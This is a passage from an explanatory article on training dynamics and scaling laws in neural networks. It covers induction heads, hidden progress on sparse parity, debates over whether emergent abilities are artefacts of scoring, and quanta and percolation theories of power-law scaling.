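The plateau can disappear if the target table is a sum of many such products and the model has equally many pairs of lists. Some of the random starting lists will then already point roughly the right way, and the model learns the pieces at different times, which blurs the transition. In simulations of a 100-by-100 table with the full 100 products, the plateau disappeared and the loss followed something closer to a power law. Switching to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, brought a plateau back. So a burst is most likely when a skill needs a few specific parts to fit together, and even then it depends on the optimiser. This is a reason to doubt that every improvement in a language model comes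 from a sudden transition.

### A transition large enough to see

The induction head, the two-head circuit that continues repeated sequences, is the best example of mutually dependent parts in language models, but its effect on loss is unusually large. When it formed, loss on the 500th token of a passage fell by about 0.25 nats relative to loss on the 50th, which is 2,500 times what one skill contributes in the 10,000-skill example. The aggregate loss curve briefly steepens during this transition and flattens throughout the rest of training.

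Olsson and colleagues tested the link between the heads and the jump by building one of the two parts into the model. They changed the architecture so that each attention head could combine the information it uses to identify a token with the same information about the previous token. This let a single layer do the job that normally takes two. One-layer models, which otherwise never show the jump, now showed it, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. This result would be expected if the plateau lasts until the network's parts become useful to each other. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the improvement that the models gained from context.

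Later work on simplified tasks supports this account. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that loss dropped suddenly as the circuit formed, and that first-layer heads helped with predictions on their own early in training but not by the end. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that just three dimensions of the weights accounted for the circuit's emergence in a modified network. The time the circuit took to emerge grew with the square of the context length.

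The evidence is much weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues saved their small models every 50 steps, which gave about 40 checkpoints within the transition. They saved the larger models, of up to 13 billion parameters, only about 15 times, each time the number of steps doubled. For most of these models, a single checkpoint falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so the jump could have any shape between the checkpoints on either side. The transition also looks much narrower on a linear axis than on a logarithmic one. In a large model it falls roughly 1–2% of the way through training and takes up only about 1% of the run, but the number of tokens doubles in that time, which is a fairly ordinary distance on a logarithmic axis.

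The bump may reflect more than one transition. Olsson and colleagues suggest that it could mark the point at which a model learns to pass information between layers in general, which would let many other circuits form at the same time. If so, the formation of induction heads is one of many simultaneous transitions, and the one researchers happened to recognise. The bump would still be an exception, since the rest of the curve has nothing comparable.

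### Steady progress beneath a flat loss

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a network is learning anything during a plateau, while its loss stays flat. It uses a task called sparse parity, in which the input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The network has to discover which k. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. Finding part of the right triple doesn't help, because the product of two right values and one wrong one matches the correct answer only half the time.

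Many kinds of network solved the puzzle, usually after a long plateau and a sudden drop in error. They trained on fresh examples throughout, so this wasn't grokking in the strict sense.

Networks do not seem to find the right combination by random search. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but Barak and colleagues saw no run succeed near the start in a million trials. The time a network took also depended much more on its starting weights than on which examples it saw. A wider network should speed up a random search by trying more combinations in parallel, but the benefit of extra width levelled off.

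Their explanation is that the gradient contains a faint signal from the first step. When k is even, a case they could work out exactly, the average gradient is slightly larger for each of the k relevant weights than for the irrelevant ones. The difference shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so for k = 4 a string four times as long makes it about eight times smaller. It can't be seen in any single example, but training adds up the gradients from thousands of them. Barak and colleagues measured how far the most-changed weight had moved from its starting value, and this distance grew steadily while loss and accuracy stayed flat. The same measure behaved differently on random labels, where there was nothing to learn.

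They proved that a plateau must occur in an idealised network that multiplies k sums together, each covering a separate share of the inputs. Each relevant weight grows in proportion to the product of the others, as with Saxe and colleagues' a and b, but with more factors. With three equal factors, a weight grows at a rate equal to its square, so it takes half of the time before takeoff to double. For k of at least 3 and long inputs, the network's error rate stays at 49% or more for nearly all of training.

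Like the table-of-products problem, sparse parity doesn't always produce a plateau. In two of the wider networks, whose units raised their inputs to the kth power, the error fell at a steady rate from the start. Whether learning is sudden therefore depends on the network as well as the task.

Hidden progress also makes it harder to count the transitions under way at once. On this puzzle, the network's loss shows a narrow transition near the end of training, but its weights show learning from the first step. If a language model's skills all worked this way, N·p(t)·w might be close to one when w is measured from the loss and close to N when w is measured from the weights. It could then be correct to say of the same run both that the model learns its skills in sequence and that it learns them all together, depending on the measure.

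## When a jump comes from the way a skill is scored

A skill can also seem to arrive suddenly because of how researchers score it. Many of the jumps reported in 2022 came from tests that gave no credit for partly correct answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such tests can make steady improvement look like a jump.

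### Every token has to be right

The argument starts from the scaling law. As the models in a family get larger, their loss per token falls smoothly. The probability of the correct token is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too. Many benchmarks, however, count an answer as correct only if every token matches. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability

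p^L

where L is the number of tokens in the answer (not the loss, as in earlier formulas). For a 20-token answer:

| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with a true score of 1% will more often than not get nothing right on a test of 50 questions, and its developers may conclude that it lacks the skill. Gaps between the model sizes tested also make the jump look sharper, because they leave the middle of the curve unmeasured.

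Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't independent. Questions also differ in difficulty, which can greatly change the share a model answers perfectly. Suppose answers are 20 tokens long, and a model gets every token right on half the questions and 80% of tokens right on the other half. Its average per-token accuracy is 0.90, but it answers 51% of the questions perfectly, rather than the 12% the formula predicts. The formula shows how a jump can arise, but it doesn't reliably predict the jump's exact size.

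Scoring also explains less of a jump when answers are short. In the GPT-3 results described earlier, accuracy on three-digit addition went from under 1% to 8% and then to 80%. If each answer has three digits, the formula implies per-digit accuracies of under 22%, 43% and 93%. That is still a large improvement, but it is spread over a roughly thirtyfold increase in model size and looks much less sudden.

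Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps for a different reason. The usual grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% changes the grade from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which an underlying score rises gradually with scale and the benchmark records only whether it has passed a threshold. The benchmark result will jump if the scores on most questions cross the threshold at about the same model size, but it will rise gradually if some questions are much harder than others.

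### What happened when the scores changed

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by edit distance, here the number of token changes needed to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts.

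These results show that the models were making progress that exact scoring missed, but each part of the skill may still have improved suddenly. Edit distance adds up the errors on all the digits, and in Nanda and Lieberum's small addition network each digit had its own sudden transition. Partial credit would have blended those transitions into a smoother curve. Four models are also very few for judging smoothness, especially since the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

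For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely mostly on published results. Of the 39 metrics they examined in BIG-bench, at most five showed possible jumps. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, jumps appeared under four metrics. Two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

That 92% is the share of jumps found under two strict metrics, not the share that disappeared under a more lenient one. The figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-bench tasks that use these metrics, because if most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause.

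The outputs of Google's LaMDA models were available, so the researchers could change the metric directly. They rescored tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, using the Brier score, which for a two-way choice is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave the correct option. The jumps disappeared. The direct evidence that jumps vanish therefore comes from these tasks and the two arithmetic tasks, a much smaller set than one might infer from the 92%.

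Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. Small networks that compress and rebuild images improved smoothly as they grew, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying several in a row correctly. This proves that scoring alone can produce a jump. The experiments don't establish which reported jumps arose this way, and the researchers explicitly do not claim that language models have no emergent abilities.

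### What steady progress does to probability and loss

Replacing a pass-or-fail grade with a probability doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a probability can also jump when the underlying progress is steady. If a model gives the correct token probability p, its log-odds are z = ln(p/(1−p)). Log-odds are zero when p is one half and can rise or fall without limit. The probability and the loss follow from them:

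p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

loss = −ln p = ln(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose that the log-odds start at −8 and rise by 2 every thousand steps:

| Step | Log-odds | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.03% | 8.00 |
| 1,000 | −6 | 0.2% | 6.00 |
| 2,000 | −4 | 2% | 4.02 |
| 3,000 | −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 6,000 | 4 | 98% | 0.02 |

The probability p follows an S-curve that stays almost flat for 2,000 steps, climbs steeply and then levels off. But the loss falls fastest at the start. If the log-odds grow at a constant rate r, the probability rises at the rate r·p(1−p), which is tiny while p is tiny. The loss falls at the rate r(1−p), which is close to its maximum while p is tiny and approaches zero only as p approaches 1.

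Steady growth in log-odds therefore can't produce a plateau in the loss followed by a drop. That pattern appears only if the log-odds hardly change for a while and then grow faster, so it is stronger evidence of a transition than a jump in accuracy or probability.

But an early fall in the loss doesn't rule out a later transition. A model can cut its loss from 10.8 nats to 2.3 by learning only that the next token must be one of ten digits, without learning any arithmetic. The parity experiments of Barak and colleagues showed that a network can also change internally during a plateau.

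In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) describe a case that may fit the log-odds account. They fine-tuned five small language models on ten sentences where the correct last word competed with a near-synonym, such as "shame" and "guilt". Their measure combined the model's probabilities with the similarity between the vectors that represent words. It sometimes jumped within a single training step, although the loss fell throughout.

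In their simplified account, the correct word's logit rises at a steady rate relative to those of the alternatives. If there are 100 alternatives with equal logits, and the correct word's logit is higher by ζ, its probability is e^ζ/(e^ζ + 100). This is about 1% when ζ is 0 and reaches one half only when ζ is ln 100, or about 4.6.

The researchers froze the word vectors to test whether a sudden rearrangement of them caused the jumps. All ten sentences still jumped in one model, so rearrangement can't be the explanation there, but none jumped in another. The other weights could still change in both models. The study illustrates how a steady change can look sudden, but ten hand-picked sentences can't show how common this is.

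### The choice of horizontal axis

A linear or logarithmic horizontal axis can also change how abrupt progress looks. Suppose that accuracy rises by one percentage point every 10,000 steps and reaches 100% at step 1,000,000. This is a straight line on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis running from step 100 to step 1,000,000, accuracy is 1% halfway across and 10% three-quarters of the way across, then rises to 100% in the last quarter.

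The axis also affects how wide a transition looks, depending on when in the run it happens. A transition from step 10,000 to step 30,000 lasts as long as one from step 800,000 to step 820,000, but on a logarithmic axis the later one is about 45 times narrower. A linear axis can instead make early changes look narrow, as with the induction-head transition.

Even when performance is measured by loss, whether a transition looks sudden depends on whether training steps are plotted on a linear or a logarithmic axis. In the log-odds example, the loss falls by 0.2 nats between steps 10 and 100, by 1.8 between steps 100 and 1,000, and by 6 between steps 1,000 and 10,000. On a logarithmic axis, this looks like a plateau followed by a drop, even though the log-odds grew steadily throughout. A curve that is flat and then drops on a linear axis also does so on a logarithmic one, but the reverse isn't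 always true, so the linear axis is the stricter test of whether a transition starts suddenly. Almost any slowing curve appears to level off on a linear axis, so the logarithmic axis is better for testing whether the transition has ended.

Replying to critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei defended using a logarithmic axis to compare models of different sizes because developers increase size by multiples. Google's PaLM models, for example, have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Wei also replotted one of the original examples on a linear axis and could still see the jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters. A logarithmic axis suits a developer who wants to know how many times larger the next model must be, but it is less suitable for judging whether a skill arrived suddenly within one training run.

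### Tasks that allow no partial credit

The jumps still matter even when scoring explains them, because people often need an answer that is entirely right. In Wei's example, a user needs the sum of 15 + 23, which is 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is no more useful to that user.

Boaz Barak, who worked on the parity experiments, made a broader version of this point in his 2023 essay *Emergent abilities and grokking*. He compared a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, resemble a row of hurdles, because the model must get a series of steps right and one mistake can ruin all the steps after it. For such tasks, the p^L calculation describes how useful the model is, so the jump matters to anyone who relies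 on the result.

Barak also doubted that smoother scores would make such jumps predictable. Before any model can do a complex task, researchers may not know which simpler steps the task consists of, and would then have nothing to extrapolate. They could forecast the loss of a model trained with ten times as much computation and still not know which new tasks it would solve.

Wei and colleagues called abilities emergent partly because extrapolating from smaller models could not predict them. A smooth substitute score addresses this problem only if it helps predict the score people care about, and Wei wrote in his reply that he had seen no substantial evidence that it does. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which metrics would jump, or when.

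### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Some jumps do not disappear when the scoring changes. Wei gave the example of transliterating text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink as model size increases. Exact-match scoring can't explain this jump, because the loss falls with every small gain in the probability of the correct answer.

Stronger evidence comes from single training runs. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, with three different seeds. In every run, the loss dropped steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. At the start of the drop, some attention heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

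Chen and colleagues checked both axes by replacing accuracy on the grammar test with the relative probability of the grammatical sentence, and the step count with measures of how far the weights had moved. The transitions remained. The result with probabilities isn't decisive, since a steady rise in log-odds would also produce an S-curve, but the steep drop in the loss is much harder to explain that way. The researchers also penalised attention between grammatically related words during training, and neither the attention pattern nor the grammatical ability clearly emerged. They acknowledged that a different architecture or optimiser might make the transitions gradual.

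For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many copies of the same small model with different seeds. On an addition task, the copies split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer, so the scoring didn't create the gap, at least on this task.

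*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that performance on its own set of tests swings back and forth during pretraining, even when the score is the difference between the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. Steadily rising log-odds could make that score climb sharply but could not make it fall. But performance was stable on ten common datasets, so the swings may be limited to particular kinds of test.

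### Benchmark jumps and the case for concurrent transitions

Because of these exceptions, the scoring argument hasn't settled the debate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps, and that researchers still can't reliably tell which jumps reflect a real change in the model's mechanisms.

Schaeffer and colleagues' work weakens the conjecture that a smooth loss curve hides many small transitions, mainly because it undercuts the support that Nanda and Lieberum drew from benchmark jumps between models of different sizes. That support was already indirect, and the work showed that exact-match accuracy can jump without any sudden change in the model. It doesn't affect the evidence from sudden falls in loss during training, including the one that accompanies induction heads, but researchers have documented far fewer of these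 falls than benchmark jumps.

The scoring argument doesn't show that models learn gradually, either. A smooth partial-credit score could be the average of many small transitions, as could a smooth loss curve. The p^L argument also applies to skills that a model either has or lacks. If a task needs five skills and the model learns them at different times, it will fail the task until it has all five. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves were very interested in the hypothesis that language modelling breaks down into discrete subtasks of this kind.

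## How discrete skills could add up to a power law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, developed the idea of discrete subtasks into a theory of the scaling law. They assume that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure for adding numbers, and a model either has it or lacks it. If predicting text requires some quanta much more often than others, learning the most frequently needed ones first can lower the average loss along a power law.

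### From three assumptions to a scaling law

The theory has three assumptions. The first is that predicting text breaks down into separate quanta, and that a model's loss depends only on which of them it has learned. The second is that well-trained models learn the most useful quanta first, so a better model has learned more quanta from the same ordered list. The third is that the frequencies with which the quanta are used in predicting text follow a power law.

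Number the quanta by how often text uses them, starting with the most used. In the simplest version, each token depends on exactly one quantum, and the share of tokens that depend on quantum k is

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the shares add up to one. Suppose that the loss on a token is b nats before the model learns the relevant quantum and a nats afterwards. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

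L_n = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens that depend on quanta the model still lacks. For large n, an integral approximates the sum, and integrating k^(−(α+1)) from n upwards gives n^(−α)/α. Therefore

L_n ≈ a + (b − a)·n^(−α) / (α·ζ(α+1))

The loss above the floor a falls as n^(−α). Both a and b can differ between quanta. Michaud and colleagues tried other choices, such as giving rarer quanta a higher starting loss, and got exact power laws or power laws with a small logarithmic correction.

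To derive a scaling law in model size, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A model with N parameters then has room for N/C quanta, and its loss falls as N^(−α).

The exponent for data is smaller because later quanta are rarer. If a model needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it, then with D training examples it learns every quantum for which D·p_k is at least τ. The number of quanta learned grows as D^(1/(α+1)), so the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The exponent for training steps is the same if the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k.

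Suppose that α is 0.4, and that learning a quantum takes the loss on its tokens from 1 nat to zero:

| Quanta learned | Share of tokens using the last one | Loss remaining (nats) | Parameters, relative to one quantum | Steps, relative to the first quantum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.31 | 10 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.13 | 100 | 630 |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 0.05 | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.00008% | 0.02 | 10,000 | 400,000 |

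Every tenfold increase in quanta removes about 60% of the remaining loss and requires ten times as many parameters but 25 times as many steps.

Language models have a much smaller exponent. At α = 0.083, the value Michaud and colleagues measured for one family of models, a model with a million quanta would still lack the quanta needed to predict about 30% of tokens.

The theory treats parameters and data as separate limits, and the tighter one determines how many quanta the model learns. In practice, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, larger networks learn more efficiently, and developers can trade parameters against data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) offers a formula in which model size and the amount of unique data jointly determine the number of quanta, interpolating smoothly between the two limiting cases. The theory's original assumptions don't imply this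 or any other particular joint formula.

### Tokens that need one quantum or several

Michaud and colleagues borrow two words from genetics to describe how tokens depend on quanta. A token is monogenic if its prediction depends on a single quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene. It is polygenic if several quanta contribute, as when predicting the next word depends on grammar, the topic of the passage and a fact about the person being described.

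Only monogenic tokens, whose loss depends on a single quantum, should reliably show clean jumps. If learning one quantum cuts a token's loss by 3 nats, the whole drop happens at one model scale. If ten quanta learned at different scales each cut it by 0.3 nats, the loss falls in ten small steps, which will look like a slope on a plot of half a dozen model sizes. A polygenic token could still jump if the model learned its quanta close together.

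The derivation of the power law can hold despite this complication. If each quantum lowers the loss by a fixed amount wherever it applies, and these reductions add together, the average loss is still a sum over quanta weighted by frequency.

Michaud and colleagues plotted the loss on individual tokens against model size. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular size, but more typically it improved at several sizes. They inferred that most tokens are polygenic, meaning that several skills affect how well a model predicts them.

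That inference assumes the theory is true. A gradual curve could come from many quanta or from a skill with no discrete parts, and without an independent way to count quanta, the theory can fit almost any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

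The sharp curves are also uncertain, because they come from one model at each size. Michaud and colleagues note that averaging over several seeds might turn some of the jumps into gradual declines. The token-level measurements by Wang and colleagues (2026) are a more direct test.

### Five hundred puzzles in one network

To test whether the mechanism could work, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset that satisfied their assumptions. It combined 500 versions of Barak and colleagues' sparse parity puzzle. In each version, a different set of three bits out of 100 determined the answer, and extra bits at the start of the input indicated which version to solve. The versions' frequencies followed the formula for p_k with α = 0.4. In a batch of 20,000 examples, the most common version appeared about 6,900 times and the rarest about once.

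The loss on each puzzle plateaued and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of the puzzles' frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. The same pattern appeared when the researchers varied the width of the network or the size of the training set, with each puzzle having a rough threshold below which the network failed to learn it. The experiment shows with hundreds of skills what Nanda and Lieberum could show only with the six or sixteen digits of a sum.

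The exponents did not match the theory exactly. Learning time grew as p_k^(−0.81) instead of p_k^(−1), so the network learned rare puzzles sooner than expected. The exponent for the fall in loss with training steps was about 0.45, but the predicted value was 0.29. Accounting for the faster learning of rare puzzles raises the prediction only to about 0.35. The limited number of puzzles probably explains part of the remaining gap. The theory assumes an endless list, but there were only 500 puzzles, so little loss remained once the network had learned most of them.

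Michaud and colleagues built discrete skills with power-law frequencies into their data, so their experiment shows that smooth scaling can arise this way but gives no evidence that text has the same structure.

### The search for quanta in Pythia

To study text, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. They recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for models ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors. The average loss of the six smaller models fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model did not fit the trend, and they excluded it from the measurement.

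Tokens with losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, as expected if scaling adds quanta. But these tokens contributed little to the average loss, which came mostly from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats. Unlike losses on the parity puzzles, the token losses also didn't separate into a learned group and an unlearned group. So the simplest version of the theory, in which each token depends on one quantum and has one of the same two loss values, doesn't describe language models.

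The researchers then tried to find the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted with a loss under 0.1 nats. For each token, they computed the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on that token. If a model uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions, so the researchers grouped tokens with similar gradients into clusters.

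Many of the clusters made sense. One contained tokens that continued a numerical sequence, although the numbers differed. Most clusters contained predictions of the same token, usually for a recognisable reason.

If the clusters were quanta, their sizes should follow the same power law as p_k. With α = 0.083, a plot of size against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and described the agreement as very rough. When they tried the method on the parity puzzles, where they knew the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1.

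This match is weaker than it looks, because the scaling law depends on how far the slope is from −1. A slope of −1.24 implies an α of 0.24, almost three times the measured value of 0.083. Halving the loss above the floor would take 18 times as many parameters if α were 0.24, but takes about 4,200 times as many at the measured value. An error of 0.2 in the slope covers both cases, so the cluster sizes could hardly have contradicted the theory.

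The theory also implies that the exponent for data should be slightly smaller than the one for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite. Michaud and colleagues compared the two exponents across many published studies and judged the results too messy to support or contradict their model. In Pythia's training curves, they measured exponents for steps between 0.037 and 0.06, below the 0.077 implied by a parameter exponent of 0.083. Exponents for steps also depend heavily on how researchers treat the floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate floor for each model size and got an exponent more than ten times as large as those measured for Pythia.

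### Sequential at first, then increasingly concurrent

As Michaud and colleagues state it, the theory describes what a model has learned by a given point but not how long each quantum takes to learn, so it leaves open whether the model learns quanta one at a time or several at once. Nam and colleagues fill this gap with equations for how a model learns each skill.

Their model works like the linear network that Saxe and colleagues solved, with skills in place of modes. All skills have the same strength, but they differ in frequency. A skill that applies to twice as many training examples receives twice the push per step. If f₀ is the fraction of the skill present at the start, the fraction learned by time t is

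f_k(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/f₀ − 1)·e^(−2·p_k·t))

with time in suitable units. This is the same S-curve as before, and the skills again grow independently from time zero. The model is half-way through skill k at

t_k = ln(1/f₀ − 1) / (2·p_k)

which grows as k^(α+1). The time from 10% to 90% is ln(81)/(2·p_k), and it grows in the same proportion. If f₀ is 0.001, every transition therefore lasts 64% as long as the time the skill took to reach its half-way point.

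The gaps between skills behave differently. The half-way points of skills k and k+1 differ by a fraction of about (α+1)/k of the time elapsed. With α = 0.4, the second skill takes 2.6 times as long as the first, but the 1,001st takes only 0.14% longer than the 1,000th. The transitions of rare skills are much wider than the gaps between them, so more and more of them overlap as training proceeds. The formula for f_k gives the number of skills between 10% and 90% learned at any time:

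| Skill at its half-way point | Skills under way if f₀ = 0.001 | Skills under way if f₀ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 5 | 3 |
| 100th | 49 | 24 |
| 1,000th | about 500 | about 230 |

If language models learned this way, they would learn their most common skills almost one after another and rarer ones over overlapping periods. No two skills would be synchronised, because each would be half learned at a different time.

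Nam and colleagues emphasise the sequential case, which they call stage-like training, where the model finishes learning one skill before it visibly begins the next. They show that this occurs when the starting values are small enough, and suggest that it explains how training a real network could produce the behaviour the quanta theory describes. But the starting value has to shrink very fast as the list gets longer. To separate the 1,000th skill from the 1,001st in the example above, f₀ would need more than 1,300 zeros after the decimal point. Stage-like training is realistic for the first few skills on a list, but it can't describe thousands of independent skills with power-law frequencies.

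Nam and colleagues compared their equations with a small neural network that learned five parity puzzles. A real network must also learn which bits matter, so it is slower than the solvable model. They measured this delay by training a network on a single puzzle, which took 22 times as long to learn, and applied the same factor to all five. The equations then predicted when the network would begin to solve each puzzle. With similar adjustments, they also predicted how many examples and hidden units each puzzle would require. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the time at which the network began to solve each puzzle also grew as k^(α+1).

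Five puzzles are too few to test the prediction about overlap, because in the theory the first five skills on such a list barely overlap. The network also took longer to finish learning each puzzle than the equations predicted. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the several hidden units that shared the work, each following its own S-curve at its own speed. Taking longer to finish would increase the overlap.

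The largest simplification is that each example involves exactly one skill, so skills can't help or hinder one another. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out complex interactions, and Michaud and colleagues say that quanta might form a hierarchy in which some depend on others. Such dependencies would make learning more sequential than the equations imply.

### Power laws from finer and finer approximation

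In an older explanation of scaling laws, proposed by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, a network approximates a smooth function rather than learning discrete skills. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues extended the idea from model size to data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) briefly explains the reasoning.

Flat steps can approximate a smooth curve. Doubling the number of steps halves their width, so the typical error halves and the squared error falls to a quarter. Sloping segments follow the curve more closely, and halving their width cuts the typical error to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth.

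More dimensions make the improvement slower. To halve the width of every piece of a surface, one needs four times as many pieces, and in D dimensions one needs 2^D times as many. With N pieces, the width of each is proportional to N^(−1/D), so the squared error falls as

N^(−c/D)

where c is 2 for flat pieces and 4 for sloping ones. (Some unusually simple functions allow faster progress.) D is not the number of values in the input. It is the dimension of the data manifold, the smaller set of directions in which real data vary. If this formula applied directly to language models, with c = 4, an exponent of 0.083 would correspond to about 48 dimensions.

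On this account, a larger model divides the same function into finer pieces, and its predictions improve slightly almost everywhere. Scores on a strict benchmark could still jump, for the reasons Schaeffer and colleagues gave, but there would be no reason to expect a jump in the loss on an individual token. The theory therefore makes the same prediction as the quanta theory about average loss, but a different one about individual tokens.

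Bahri and colleagues also connect scaling to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which measure how much the network's representations of the data vary in each direction. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) notes that this work and a related theory by Alexander Maloney and colleagues both assume that the eigenvalues follow a power law. The quanta theory makes a similar assumption about frequencies. Each theory derives the power law in the loss from another power law in the data or the network, but doesn't explain where that one comes from.

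### An attempt to unite the two

Brill tries to explain where the power law in the data comes from. He treats every possible input as a point on a grid and joins two neighbouring points if the same rule gives the right answer for both. Connected points form a cluster, and each cluster is a subtask with its own rule. Brill argues that a general-purpose learner starts with no knowledge of its subject, so he treats the pattern of joins as random. This lets him use percolation theory, the mathematics of how random connections on a grid form clusters.

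The result depends on the share of neighbours that join. When this share is low, the data consist of many separate clusters. At a critical value, the cluster sizes follow a power law, and Brill identifies the clusters with Michaud and colleagues' quanta. Above that value, one giant cluster dominates, and the task becomes approximating a single function, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory. Both explanations could be right, for different kinds of data.

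Even at the critical value, a model can learn one of Brill's quanta partially. As the model devotes more capacity to a cluster, it approximates that cluster's rule more closely, and its loss on the cluster falls as a power of that capacity. An ideal small model uses all its capacity on the largest cluster. As capacity grows, it starts on the next cluster once doing so would bring a bigger gain, while continuing to refine the first. Many subtasks therefore improve together as models grow, and none has to improve suddenly.

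The theory also predicts that, on a grid with at least six dimensions, the critical case gives α = 1 and each cluster has a dimension of 4. For networks that approximate functions with linear pieces, c/D is then also 1, so they are at the border between the two kinds of scaling.

An exponent of 1 is about twelve times what Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia. The comparison isn't exact, because Brill counts independent adjustable quantities instead of parameters and doesn't settle how to convert between them. Above the critical value, the dimension can be much higher, which makes the exponent smaller. Brill tested the theory on toy datasets generated from percolation simulations, so it remains a proposal about how text might be structured.

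### The same curve without any transitions

The aggregate power law cannot show whether a model learned its skills through a sequence of separate transitions or many overlapping ones, because both give the same curve. In the formula of Nam and colleagues, frequency and time appear only as the product p_k·t, so all skills follow the same curve at different speeds. Nam and colleagues use this property to derive the exponent α/(α+1) without assuming that skills arrive one at a time.

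The argument also works without an S-curve. Suppose that the loss on each skill is proportional to e^(−2·p_k·t), which falls fastest at the start and has no plateau. Frequency p_k and time t again appear only as a product, so adding up the skills gives the same exponent. With α = 0.4, ten times as much training cuts the total loss by about 48% in either case. On logarithmic axes, the total loss falls along a line of the same slope whether a network learns every skill through a transition or gradually.

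Measuring the exponent more precisely wouldn't settle the matter either. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) presents a later minimal model of sudden learning and scaling laws, in which the k-th component's contribution to the loss falls as k^(−α₁) and its learning speed falls as k^(−α₂). The total loss falls as t^(−(α₁−1)/α₂), so an exponent of 0.286 could come from α₁ = α₂ = 1.4, which is Nam and colleagues' case with α = 0.4, or from α₁ = 2 and α₂ = 3.5.

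Researchers are still proposing other possible causes. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work in which models trained on random walks around a network of points scaled as a power law, although the data had no obvious power-law structure. They also cite an explanation based on superposition, where a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere. Researchers therefore can't tell from a power law alone whether a model learned its skills suddenly, or even whether it learned separate skills at all. But the theories make different predictions about the loss on individual tokens, which can be measured directly.

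## What appears when the loss is taken apart

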